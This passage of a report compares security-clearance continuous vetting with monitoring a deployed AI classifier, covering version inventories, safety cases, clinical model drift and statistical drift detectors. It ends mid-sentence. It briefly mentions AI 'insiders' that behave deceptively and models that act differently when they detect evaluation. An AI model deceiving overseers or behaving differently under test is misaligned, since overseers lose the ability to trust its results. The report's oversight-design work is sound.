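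This is strong evidence against treating reinvestigation as a reliable standard, but weaker evidence for continuous vetting. Ames had paid cash for a house and made large cash deposits, so automated financial checks might well have flagged him. But a spy who took little money and stayed out of trouble with the police could pass every record check for decades. Known spies are also too few and too different from one another to give a meaningful detection rate for either method.

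More common problems, such as debts, arrests and drug use, could yield one. When agencies still reinvestigated enrolled people, each reinvestigation could show what the automated checks had missed. DCSA retired its reinvestigation products in June 2026, which largely removed that source of information. The government could recover much of it by fully reinvestigating a small random sample of enrolled people each year, including people who had never produced an alert. Sampling one in a thousand of the 3.6 million clearance holders would mean 3,600 investigations a year, which would cost about $20 million at RAND's price for a Top Secret investigation.

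## Which parts of continuous vetting have a counterpart for a deployed model?

Most steps of continuous vetting have a workable counterpart for a deployed model. The record check is the hardest to copy because it relies on records that banks, courts and police forces keep for their own purposes, and hardly anyone outside the operator keeps records on a model.

In the nearest published proposal, *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) apply personnel security to AI "insiders", systems that behave harmfully after an organisation has trusted them with access. They look for AI equivalents of the measures an organisation takes before it trusts a person, such as vetting, and afterwards, such as monitoring. For example, a model card, in which a developer sets out a model's purpose and test results, could serve as a CV.

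Martin and Mercer are mainly concerned with a language model that behaves deceptively or that a hostile state has manipulated. The infrared classifier is more likely to fail simply because its performance declines. They also don't go through continuous vetting step by step, and no other published work appears to have done so. The table below is therefore an original comparison, and nobody has tried it out as a scheme. It covers the four steps in DCSA (2022) (alert, assessment, investigation and determination) and the arrangements around them.

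| Continuous vetting | Counterpart for a deployed model | Difference that affects the design |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Entry in an inventory of deployed models and versions | A model can change overnight and keep its name |
| Record checks | Monitors on inputs, outputs and errors | The operator has to create the records |
| Thresholds in business rules | Thresholds on monitored figures | No common standard supplies them |
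| Confirming that a record is correct and about this person | Confirming that an alert is real and about this version | An alert may be a statistical fluke |
| Investigation | Root-cause analysis | Engineers can rerun the case at will |
| Adjudication | Decision by an official who can restrict or withdraw the model | All copies share a fault |
| Self-reporting | Fault logs and users' reports | A model cannot log a mistake it has no means of detecting |
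| Five-year questionnaire | Scheduled revalidation | The questionnaire updates a file, while revalidation tests performance |
| Accepting another agency's clearance | Reusing another operator's test evidence | Test results depend on local conditions |

### An inventory of exact versions

The operator's counterpart to enrolling people is keeping a list of its models. The *Frontier AI Security Checklist* from the security company Palo Alto Networks recommends recording each model's provider, version, owner, business purpose, hosting and risk tier. For the missile classifier, the entry should also name the sensor, the software that cleans up its signal and the threshold of 0.8, because changing any of them can change the results.

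A model's version matters more than its name because a supplier can replace all of the model's weights overnight without changing what users see on the screen, whereas a cleared person changes gradually and keeps the same fingerprints. Engineers can detect an unannounced replacement with a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files do. The inventory stores the approved version's hash, and the system won't start a model whose hash differs. If the model runs on the supplier's own servers, the operator can't compute the hash and has to rely on a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of changes.

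Comparing hashes shows whether a model has changed, but not what the change did. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reports experiments that applied four updates in turn to two language models, covering medicine, law, policy and a set of edited facts. On subjects the updates weren't meant to affect, behaviour drifted from the original by 19.0 percent in one model and 41.1 percent in the other. A training method that anchored each model to its earlier behaviour cut the drift to 4.3 and 5.8 percent. Some changed answers may be better, and the results may not carry over to an infrared classifier, which is far simpler than a language model. Still, an operator shouldn't treat a supplier's description of an update as a complete list of what changed.

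An approval should therefore cover one exact version, so a nuclear warning model would have to stay unchanged between approvals. This rules out continuous updating, in which monitoring results constantly feed back into the model. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) compares that approach with two others.

### Building the records

Outside records are useful partly because the person they concern usually can't edit them. A satellite operator would have to save its own records: the raw recordings, the classifier's scores, the version that produced each score and, where possible, the correct answers. The organisation that wants to keep the model in use would then also produce the evidence about it, so a separate team could hold the logs. Saving recordings before any software processes them would help engineers tell a faulty classifier from a faulty input.

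There is little official guidance on how to monitor deployed AI models. The main US document so far is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, and groups monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The comparison with continuous vetting mostly concerns functionality, meaning whether the system still works as intended.

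The report lists problems but sets no requirements. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, had too few good ground-truth labels, and had difficulty collecting logs from systems spread over many machines. One asked how to monitor an "air-gapped" system, which is cut off from outside networks, as a classified warning system would likely be. Another asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The same ambiguity exists in personnel vetting, where some checks have run only once a year.

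Later NIST documents give more practical advice on incidents. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), NIST, NSA and CISA told organisations to validate and secure their monitors, but the practices are voluntary and mainly for those training or evaluating highly capable AI agents.

Outside records exist in a few fields. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes ACR Assess-AI, a programme that monitors medical imaging AI across several healthcare facilities. If it detects a decline in performance, clinical administrators can review the cases and feed the outcomes back into the monitoring. A hospital can then learn whether its results are unusual. Missile warning, however, has very few operators, and they would be reluctant to pool their recordings.

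Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep a sort of criminal record of wrongdoing by AI systems. This would help most with commercial models that many organisations use, since a classifier built for one satellite network would have no record anywhere else.

### From alert to decision

Participants in the NIST workshops wanted "deviation thresholds", limits on how far a model's performance may move from an agreed baseline before someone has to review it. There is no national threshold, so an operator has to set its own by weighing missed problems against false alarms.

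An analyst's first checks on a new vetting alert all apply to a deployed model too. Suppose the number of events scoring above 0.8 doubles in a day. An analyst would look up which satellite and version produced the scores, recalculate the figure, and ask whether engineers already know the cause, perhaps a large wildfire.

Identifying which model an alert concerns is easy because the log can attach a version number to every score. Deciding whether the alert is real is harder. An arrest is a definite event, but a monitored figure can cross its threshold by chance when nothing about the model or its data has changed.

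Finding the cause of a real problem can take much longer. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) points out that failures depend closely on the context, data and components around a model, that they can start with a data update or retraining, and that a model's behaviour is hard to explain.

Engineers have a great advantage over background investigators because they can repeat the case. They can run the same recording through the old and new versions of the signal software while keeping the classifier fixed. If only the new software leads to a wrong score, they have probably found the fault. An investigator cannot rerun a cleared person's last year without the gambling. Retesting is less reliable for models that can tell when someone is evaluating them, a problem that Rao and colleagues mention. This is a reason for caution with a language model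 that summarises warning reports, but hardly with a simple image classifier.

An official deciding about a classifier would weigh the good and the bad in its record, as an adjudicator does for a person, and also consider what could replace it. The official might keep it running but require radar confirmation, restrict it to certain regions, or withdraw it. A NIST workshop participant asked of monitoring in general, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" For the classifier, someone must be given that authority in advance.

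The decision is bigger than one about a person, because every copy of a version has the same faults. Suppose two analysts each miss 3 percent of launches, and their mistakes are independent. Both miss the same launch with probability

0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009

or about once in 1,100 launches. Two identical copies of a classifier that misses 3 percent will both miss the same launch about once in 33, if they receive the same recording. The second copy protects against a broken computer and does nothing about a blind spot.

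For the same reason, an official can't suspend one bad copy and rely on the rest, as an agency can rely on its other officers when one loses a clearance. Withdrawing the version may remove a whole layer of warning, so the operator needs a fallback ready, such as human analysts or a classifier from another team. Martin and Mercer propose using language models from different vendors to check each other. Different models are safer than copies, though they may still share errors if their developers trained them on the same data.

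### Fault reports and scheduled reviews

A model's software can log a crash, a missing input or a score close to the threshold, but not a missile that the model has confidently labelled a wildfire, because nothing in the system registers an error. The better counterpart to self-reporting by cleared personnel is therefore a report from the people who use the model and compare its warnings with other evidence.

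Officers may not report much. In the Defense Department's study of self-reporting, most arrests had no matching report. An officer has less reason to hide a classifier's mistake than an arrest, but may not know where to report it. Participants in a NIST workshop complained of weak incentives to report AI incidents and confusion about where to report them. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin from NIST, still lists incident information sharing as future work.

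The five-year questionnaire, which mainly keeps a person's details current, is the weakest match in the table. Its closest equivalent would be a scheduled review of the inventory entry, where the owner confirms the model's purpose, sensor and software and lists anything that has changed in the outside world. Full revalidation is much closer to periodic reinvestigation. An operator who copied continuous vetting exactly would update the inventory entry every five years but never repeat the full validation.

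### Evidence from another operator

One agency can accept another's clearance partly because both follow common rules. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) require consistent practices across the executive branch. Common test methods would similarly help agencies accept each other's AI evaluations, and NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support AI evaluation when the government buys systems. But a model's test score may no longer apply when the data changes, whereas a person's debts and arrests remain relevant when they change employer.

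*Available Guardrails* (2026) illustrates a problem with systems that answer only when they are confident enough. In one test of a system that sorts requests, 6.25 percent of the evaluation data fell outside the categories it could handle. When that share rose to 30 percent, the unadjusted system's precision (the proportion of its accepted answers that were right) fell to 75.3 percent. Exact adjustment for the new mix restored precision to 93.5 percent, but the system then answered only 45.5 percent of requests.

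A second operator should therefore ask for results by category as well as the overall figure. In the earlier missile example, the classifier caught 99 percent of long burns and 80 percent of short ones. An operator facing a different mix could recalculate the average from those two figures, but not from the 97.1 percent overall figure alone. The recalculation still assumes that the classifier performs as well on each kind of launch with the new operator's sensor as it did with the original one, which only local tests can establish.

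### Dynamic safety cases

Some safety engineers already connect monitoring to approval more closely than continuous vetting does. They use a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. In a dynamic safety case, monitoring data can change the argument after deployment. Denney and Pai's *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) develops this idea from their earlier work at NASA's Ames Research Center.

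They attach indicators to the claims. Each indicator has a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the time or number of operations over which the metric is measured. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a neural network and optical sensors. If the limit is one sideways overrun per million taxi operations, counting overruns would take far too long to give useful warning, so the engineers can also set indicators for the safeguards that prevent an overrun, such as how often the neural network fails to disengage when it should.

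The method also aims to catch "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safeguards to improve performance and don't notice the added risk because no accident follows. Something similar could happen in a warning centre if officers stopped waiting for radar confirmation because the classifier had been right for months, and the classifier's own scores would look normal throughout.

For the missile classifier, a dynamic safety case could derive a threshold from the claim it protects. Let s be the share of launches with short burns. The expected detection rate is

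0.99 × (1 − s) + 0.80 × s = 0.99 − 0.19s

If the approval requires at least 95 percent, the claim fails once s exceeds 0.04 ÷ 0.19, or about 21 percent. An indicator could track s over recent launches and alert the official as s approaches 21 percent. The formula would be wrong if the classifier got worse at recognising either kind of burn, so the case would need separate evidence for the 99 and 80 percent figures.

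A standard for autonomous vehicles, UL 4600, already includes indicators of this type. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that when an indicator crosses its threshold, the associated claim no longer holds. Engineers can update indicators during operation, after an event such as a major software release, or at long intervals. These options correspond closely to monitoring, recertification and scheduled revalidation. According to *CUBICS* (2026), most monitors still report only whether the system has violated a limit and don't estimate how likely a failure is.

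Practical use seems limited so far. Denney and Pai had only a preliminary version in their software tool. The 2026 literature review gives one automotive example, SMIRK, which combines a safety case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. For the most advanced general-purpose models, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) called for research on when and how developers should update a case after deployment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that research is still needed on rules for deciding which claims a change invalidates. A new component that works with the rest of the system exactly as the old one did might need only local checks, while a change in how the parts divide the work could undermine several claims.

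## How fast does a deployed model's performance decay?

To schedule the next full revalidation, an operator needs to know how quickly an unchanged model gets worse. The best evidence comes from medicine. Clinical prediction models estimate a patient's risk of an event, such as dying after surgery, and the hospital usually finds out soon afterwards whether it happened. Researchers can therefore run a model built years ago on the records of later patients and score every prediction. Over a decade, some of these models became badly wrong, while the performance of others hardly changed. At one hospital, a switch to new software made even models that researchers were retraining every year perform far worse.

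### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

A prediction model can be right in two ways. The first is discrimination, which means ranking patients who go on to have the event as higher risk than those who don't. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

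Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10 percent will have the event. A simple summary is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events that occurred divided by the number the model predicted. A ratio below 1 means the model overpredicts.

A model's discrimination can hold steady while its calibration worsens. Suppose a model gives 1,000 surgical patients a 2 percent risk of death and another 1,000 an 8 percent risk. At first, 20 and 80 of them die, exactly as predicted. Some years later, surgeons have halved the death rate, so 10 and 40 die in two similar groups. The high-risk patients still die four times as often as the others, and the AUC falls only from 0.66 to 0.65, but the model predicts 100 deaths when only 50 occur.

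A doctor can still use this model to see the sickest patients first, but will make mistakes if decisions depend on whether the estimated risk passes a fixed threshold. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give the example of recommending a biopsy when the risk of serious prostate cancer is at least 10 percent. If the model overestimates risk, many men will have biopsies they don't need. The infrared classifier also has a fixed threshold, 0.8. It could still rank launches above wildfires even if a score of 0.8 meant something quite different from what it meant at approval.

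### Four things that can change

If a hospital starts admitting older patients, the model's inputs change, but a model that handles age correctly will predict higher risks for them and can stay calibrated. Its discrimination (how well it ranks patients by risk) may fall if the new patients are more alike, because similar patients are harder to rank.

An illness may become rarer. If patients with and without it look the same as before and only their proportions have changed, every predicted risk is now too high. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the right correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor:

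new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate ÷ odds at the old base rate)

If kidney injury falls from 7.7 to 6.2 percent of admissions, each patient's predicted odds should be multiplied by 0.79. A predicted risk of 20 percent then becomes about 16.5 percent, and the ranking of patients by risk stays the same.

A change in the relationship between inputs and outcome is harder to correct. For example, better treatment might make a weak heart much less dangerous during surgery without changing the risk of an emergency operation. The model then gives too much weight to a weak heart relative to other risk factors, and may rank patients wrongly as well as overestimate their risk.

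Finally, the hospital may change how it records data. If the database starts storing a patient's pulse under a new code, a model that reads the old code will no longer receive the measurement, even though the pulse itself hasn't changed.

### Slow decay in kidney and heart patients

The kidney figures come from *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017). The researchers built seven models to estimate a patient's risk of developing acute kidney injury in hospital, using data on patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003. They then tested the unchanged models on admissions from the next nine years.

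All seven models remained about as good at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, with AUCs of roughly 0.75, but they overestimated risk as kidney injury became less common. This overestimation grew over time in the regression models, which add up weighted risk factors, but stayed small in the random forest and neural network models, which can represent more complicated patterns. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) found a similar pattern for deaths within 30 days of admission and concluded that regression models need more frequent checks.

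That conclusion may not hold generally. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (2025) cites a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated on later patients, while models built from decision trees made overly extreme predictions. An operator can't safely set a review interval from the type of model alone.

EuroSCORE, a formula for predicting death in hospital after heart surgery, did worse than the kidney models. Van Calster and colleagues summarise its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. The AUC did not decline steadily.

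It made sense for the predictions to rise, because the patients were older and more often had a recent heart attack. But surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare had improved by more than enough to compensate, so the death rate fell. A monitor that tracked only the model's inputs and outputs would have shown only the rise in predicted risk.

The improvement was also uneven. *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013) found that the extra risk from operating urgently had stayed fairly stable, while the risks associated with heart function and surgery on the thoracic aorta were lower than a fixed model assumed. The paper concluded that heart-surgery models need periodic refitting or continuous updating.

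The gap between predicted and actual death rates kept widening for those who still used the old formula. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, a study of UK operations between 2002 and 2016, reports that the average predicted risk for patients in their seventies rose from 7.9 to 10.6 percent while their actual death rate fell from 5.1 to 3.0 percent.

EuroSCORE II replaced the original in 2012. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 103,404 operations in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019. It overpredicted deaths throughout, but its performance did not change substantially, even though the share of planned operations fell from 75 to 54 percent. Because the formula suited Dutch patients poorly from the beginning, a local test before first use would have caught the error five years sooner than a review after five years.

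### Sudden failure after a change of software

In 2008 a Boston hospital replaced the record system in its intensive care units, which changed the codes for measurements such as heart rate (from 211 to 220045). *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) used data from 21,877 intensive care stays to work out how the switch would have affected models that predict death from a patient's first 24 hours of data.

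To simulate a careful operator, the researchers retrained each model for every year from 2003 on, using all earlier years, and tested it on the new one. The AUC of a random forest still fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. Retraining in advance could not help much, because none of the earlier records contained the new codes. Most of the models were also slow to recover, and one type of neural network began to recover only after about two years of new data.

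Clinical experts then grouped the 181 raw measurements into 68 medical concepts, so that both codes for heart rate fed the same input. This reduced the largest fall from 0.29 to 0.06. Automatic methods of grouping or compressing the data worked less well. Someone who understood what the codes meant could therefore prevent much of the damage, but more frequent retraining would not have replaced that knowledge.

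Nestor and colleagues also tested a random forest in the usual way, by mixing records from all years and splitting them at random into training and test data. It scored an AUC of 0.82. On years later than its training data, its AUC averaged 0.76 and varied far more. A test set drawn from the same years as the training data is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will perform in later years.

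### Ageing outside medicine

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested whether models get worse as time passes after training. They combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices, for a total of 128 pairs. In thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date, and compared its error with the error just after training. Performance degraded in 91 percent of the pairs.

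That figure counts the pairs in which models got worse. It doesn't measure how much worse they got or how soon, so it is not a rate of decay. The 128 pairs also aren't independent, since 15 of the datasets come from US airports and 11 from large US companies' shares. The researchers kept only datasets without abrupt changes and models that started out accurate, so the study leaves out failures like the one in Boston.

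The paper's more useful result is that performance does not always decline gradually. One neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then failed abruptly, while a simple linear model on the same data remained accurate throughout. In other cases, the worst errors grew while the typical error hardly did. An operator therefore could not assume that a year of steady results would be followed by another.

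An unchanged model is a fixed function from inputs to outputs, so its expected error can rise only if P(x, y) changes. Vela and colleagues argue that data drift cannot fully explain ageing, but their claim is better read as meaning that changes too small or too subtle to notice can badly affect one model and leave another unharmed.

### Recent studies, including models that barely aged

Several recent studies have followed models for eight years or more. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026) tests a score frozen in 2015 on four later surveys. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) does the same for a model of severe tooth loss frozen in 2016. The table compares their results with those for heart surgery.

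| Unchanged model | Period | AUC | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSCORE, Great Britain and Ireland | 2001–2011 | 0.79 to 0.85, no steady decline | Fell from 0.73 to 0.37 |
| EuroSCORE II, Netherlands | 2013–2019 | 0.82 to 0.89 | 0.50 to 0.95, overpredicting throughout |
| Adolescent suicide attempts | 2015–2023 | 0.85 to 0.86 | 0.83, 0.92, 1.02 and 0.90 in successive surveys |
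| Severe tooth loss | 2016–2024 | Fell from 0.864 to 0.850 | Fell from 1.01 to 0.79 |

Discrimination held up well in all four cases, and the errors were mainly in calibration. The suicide score's calibration fluctuated but did not steadily worsen, and it was worst at the first check.

Discrimination does not always last, though. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), which proposes a way to make clinical models more durable, reports that models built with two existing methods lost more than 17 percent of their AUC when tested on data eight years newer than the models. The loss was far smaller in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026). Researchers in Hong Kong trained a separate version of a model on each year's data from 2008 to 2017 and tested every version on patients from 2018. The version trained on 2008 data had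 an AUC of 0.852, 3 percent below the 0.878 of the version trained on 2017 data. The version trained on 2013 data performed best.

### How a useful model spoils its own record

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in 2019 that a model will appear to degrade faster the more it and the resulting treatment improve outcomes.

Suppose a model correctly estimates that each of 100 patients has a 40 percent risk of septic shock. Doctors respond by giving all of them a treatment that halves the risk, so 20 go into shock instead of 40. The observed-to-expected ratio is 0.5, the same as in the surgical example, where the model was out of date. The ratio alone is therefore not enough to tell an outdated model from an accurate one whose warnings led to effective treatment.

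Retraining can then do harm. A model refit on these records will estimate such patients' risk at 20 percent. If doctors treat only patients above 30 percent, they will stop treating this group, and 40 in every 100 will again go into shock.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, a 2023 study by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, used data from 130,000 critical care admissions to simulate how using predictive models affects later performance. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. Using a model could impair its own later performance and that of other models, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The effect can spread because doctors who prevent a kidney injury may also prevent a death, which changes the records that a separate model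 for predicting death will learn from.

The loop can also make a bad model look good. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses an artificial lung to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. The model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9 percent chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. When engineers retrain the model on these deaths, the predicted chance falls to zero. The machine may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but nobody would find out because none of them receive it.

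Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning some hospitals or teams to use a model and others to work without it, which would show its real effect on patients. Such trials are slow and expensive. Another option is to predict what would happen under a stated treatment, which requires good records of the treatment each patient received. Hospitals can also track how often clinicians follow the model's advice. If they nearly always do and fewer patients than predicted fall ill, the model may appear to be decaying because its advice is preventing illness.

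Researchers who apply a new model to old records avoid this problem, because no doctor saw the model's predictions. But hospitals were using EuroSCORE during the years studied, so part of its apparent decline could reflect extra care for patients it had marked as high-risk.

### Recalibrate, refit or leave alone

Recalibration keeps a model's ranking and changes only how its scores translate into risks. A common version adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

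new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Engineers estimate a and b from recent patients whose outcomes they know. Setting b to 1 and changing only a gives the correction described earlier for a rarer illness. As long as b is positive, recalibration doesn't change how the model ranks patients by risk, so it cannot repair lost discrimination. Refitting re-estimates all of the model's weights. It can correct a changed link between inputs and outcome, but it needs more labelled data and in effect produces a new model.

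*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026), a study of Polish intensive care patients from 2010 to 2020, illustrates how to decide whether a model needs refitting. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 links between risk factors and death differed significantly between earlier and later years, but many of these changes partly cancelled out. The fitted model still ranked later patients well and mainly overpredicted deaths, so changing only the baseline risk would have corrected most of the error.

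How often a model needs recalibrating varies a great deal. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) follows three models for surgical patients from 2014 to 2023, under a system that updated them when monitoring detected a loss of calibration. The mortality model needed recalibrating twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The updates restored both accuracy and calibration in the readmission model, but stabilised only calibration in the other two.

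Retraining a model very often seems to bring modest gains. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026), predicted and observed admission frequencies differed by about 3 percentage points on average with weekly retraining and 5 with none, over several years that included major disruptions. The model that was never retrained still came fairly close, though a five-point gap could matter to a hospital planning its beds.

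Scheduled corrections can make a model less stable. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares several policies over nine years. Periodic recalibration improved average calibration but made it fluctuate more than it did when the model was left alone. Updating only when monitoring detected drift required one retraining and two recalibrations, cost about 73 percent less than continual retraining, and kept most of its benefit.

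A detected change sometimes needs no response. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) covers models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis. Calibration shifted for the delirium and sepsis models, but not enough to make them less useful for clinical decisions.

In a certified system, recalibration and refitting would both need new approval, but recalibration is much easier to check because it changes only one or two numbers and leaves the ranking the same. Refitting can introduce errors in cases that the old model handled well.

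### What this implies for a review interval

These figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose an operator starts with a well-calibrated model and allows it to overpredict by up to 20 percent. If overprediction grows by a fraction g each year, the model reaches the limit after

ln(1.20) ÷ ln(1 + g)

years. EuroSCORE's overprediction grew by 7 or 8 percent a year, which gives about two and a half years. For the tooth-loss model, g was about 3 percent, which gives about six. The suicide score breaks the formula, because it was over the limit at its first check after two years and within it at each later one.

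A yearly calibration check would have caught the slow declines in time, but it would not have protected the Boston hospital, where the models failed because of an event whose date the hospital knew in advance. Based on the kidney data, Davis and colleagues also advised against relying only on fixed annual or twice-yearly updates. There is little evidence for any exact interval. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* (2026) reviews ten studies of models for children in intensive care and finds that none trained a model on earlier years and tested it on later ones.

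Nobody appears to have published comparable measurements for missile-warning sensors, and the medical ones are a poor substitute. Medicine mostly changes gradually, as treatments improve and populations age, while a warning classifier faces more abrupt changes, such as a new satellite, a software update or a new missile. A hostile country might also choose a rocket motor partly because it is hard to detect, whereas patients don't alter their symptoms to defeat a model. The rate of decay would then depend on that country's weapons programme, and past rates would be little help in predicting future ones.

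Feedback also works differently. A doctor can prevent the septic shock that a model predicts, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. An officer who receives a launch warning cannot undo the launch, so the classifier's record isn't distorted in that way. The record could still become misleading if analysts checked the classifier only when it raised an alarm, because they would find its false alarms but not the launches it missed.

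The largest difference is in how quickly outcomes accumulate. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. Dutch heart surgeons record about 100 deaths every three months, so van Dijk and colleagues could check EuroSCORE II each quarter. If a satellite operator obtained labelled recordings of 20 short-burn launches a year, it would need five years to collect 100, however fast the classifier was decaying.

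## Can a drop in performance be detected while the model is in use?

An operator who soon learns the correct answer to every case can detect a drop in performance and limit the chance of a false alarm. Without correct answers, an operator can measure the drop only by assuming something about how the data have changed, and can't confirm that assumption from the data. Many operators get correct answers late or for only some cases.

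### When labels arrive promptly

The simplest monitor is a control chart. Suppose an approved model makes 3 errors per 100 cases, and staff check 100 labelled cases every week. The weekly error count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. Engineers usually set the limit three standard deviations above the expected count, so nine or more errors in a week would trigger an alarm. If the true error rate rises to 7 percent, the chance of an alarm in any one week is only about one in four, because the chart uses only that week's count.

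The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954, adds up the evidence from week to week. If x_t is the number of errors in week t, then

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

The sum S starts at zero, and an alarm follows when it exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is usually about halfway between the acceptable count and the count worth detecting, so here it would be 5, halfway between 3 and 7. With h set to 6, a run of seven weeks might look like this:

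| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The alarm comes in week 7, although no single week reached nine errors. Because S can't fall below zero, a long period of good results doesn't hide a later decline. A higher h reduces false alarms but slows detection.

Engineers can calculate how often CUSUM will give a false alarm if they know the model's original error rate and its errors are independent. In practice, they only have an estimate of that rate. If a model made 30 errors on 1,000 held-out cases, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 4 percent.

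Most drift detectors for data streams track whether each prediction was right or wrong, according to *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021). In a comparison in *What Changed?* (2026), two common detectors, DDM and EDDM, gave false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried, and a third, ADWIN, missed 60 percent of the changes in one group of streams. The paper's own monitor performed best, but that result deserves less weight than the failures of the standard tools.

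### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary significance test might have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time it runs. If an operator ran an independent test every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79 percent. Making each test stricter lowers that chance but makes real changes harder to detect.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that an operator can check after every case. It has three steps:

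1. Use labelled held-out data to calculate an upper bound, U, on the model's error rate at approval.
2. After each new labelled case, calculate a lower bound, L, on the average error rate since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm if L exceeds U plus a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

The lower bound is designed to hold at all times simultaneously, however often anyone checks it. If the true average error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the operator chooses. The guarantee requires independent cases and a measure of error with a fixed maximum, but it requires no assumption about how the data change.

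The tolerance also keeps harmless shifts in the data from triggering an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Moving the digits within the frame was the only distortion that consistently raised the error rate enough to trigger an alarm, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye.

The weakness of this test is that it averages errors over the whole time since deployment, so a long period of good performance can delay the detection of a later drop. Suppose a model makes errors on 3 percent of its first 1,000 cases and on 20 percent after that. Its average error rate passes 8 percent after another 417 cases. If the good period had lasted 10,000 cases, this would take another 4,167 cases.

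To get around this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. False alarms will then eventually occur, but the average wait for one is guaranteed to be at least 1/δ cases.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, take a different approach, based on betting. For each new labelled case, the software calculates a number p, the share of earlier cases on which the model's error was larger. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and nobody can expect to profit by betting on it. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and keeps betting. A bet on unusually large errors multiplies the gambler's money by

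1.5 − p

so a case with p = 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48, while one with p = 0.9 cuts it to 60 percent. Twelve cases in a row at 0.02 would turn one unit into about 110. (The actual method spreads its bets, so the money would grow more slowly.) If nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler ever reaches c units is at most 1/c. So if the operator sets the alarm at 100 units and nothing ever changes, the chance of ever getting an alarm is at most 1 percent.

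A basic version of this test also raises alarms about harmless changes. WATCH reduces these false alarms by reweighting the earlier cases to resemble the current inputs, so a mild change in the mix of cases has little effect. An alarm then means either that the relationship between inputs and correct answers has changed or that the inputs have changed too much for the reweighting to work. A second test checks only the inputs. If the main test raises an alarm and the second does not, the relationship has probably changed.

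Prinster and colleagues compared the average number of cases needed to detect a harmful change:

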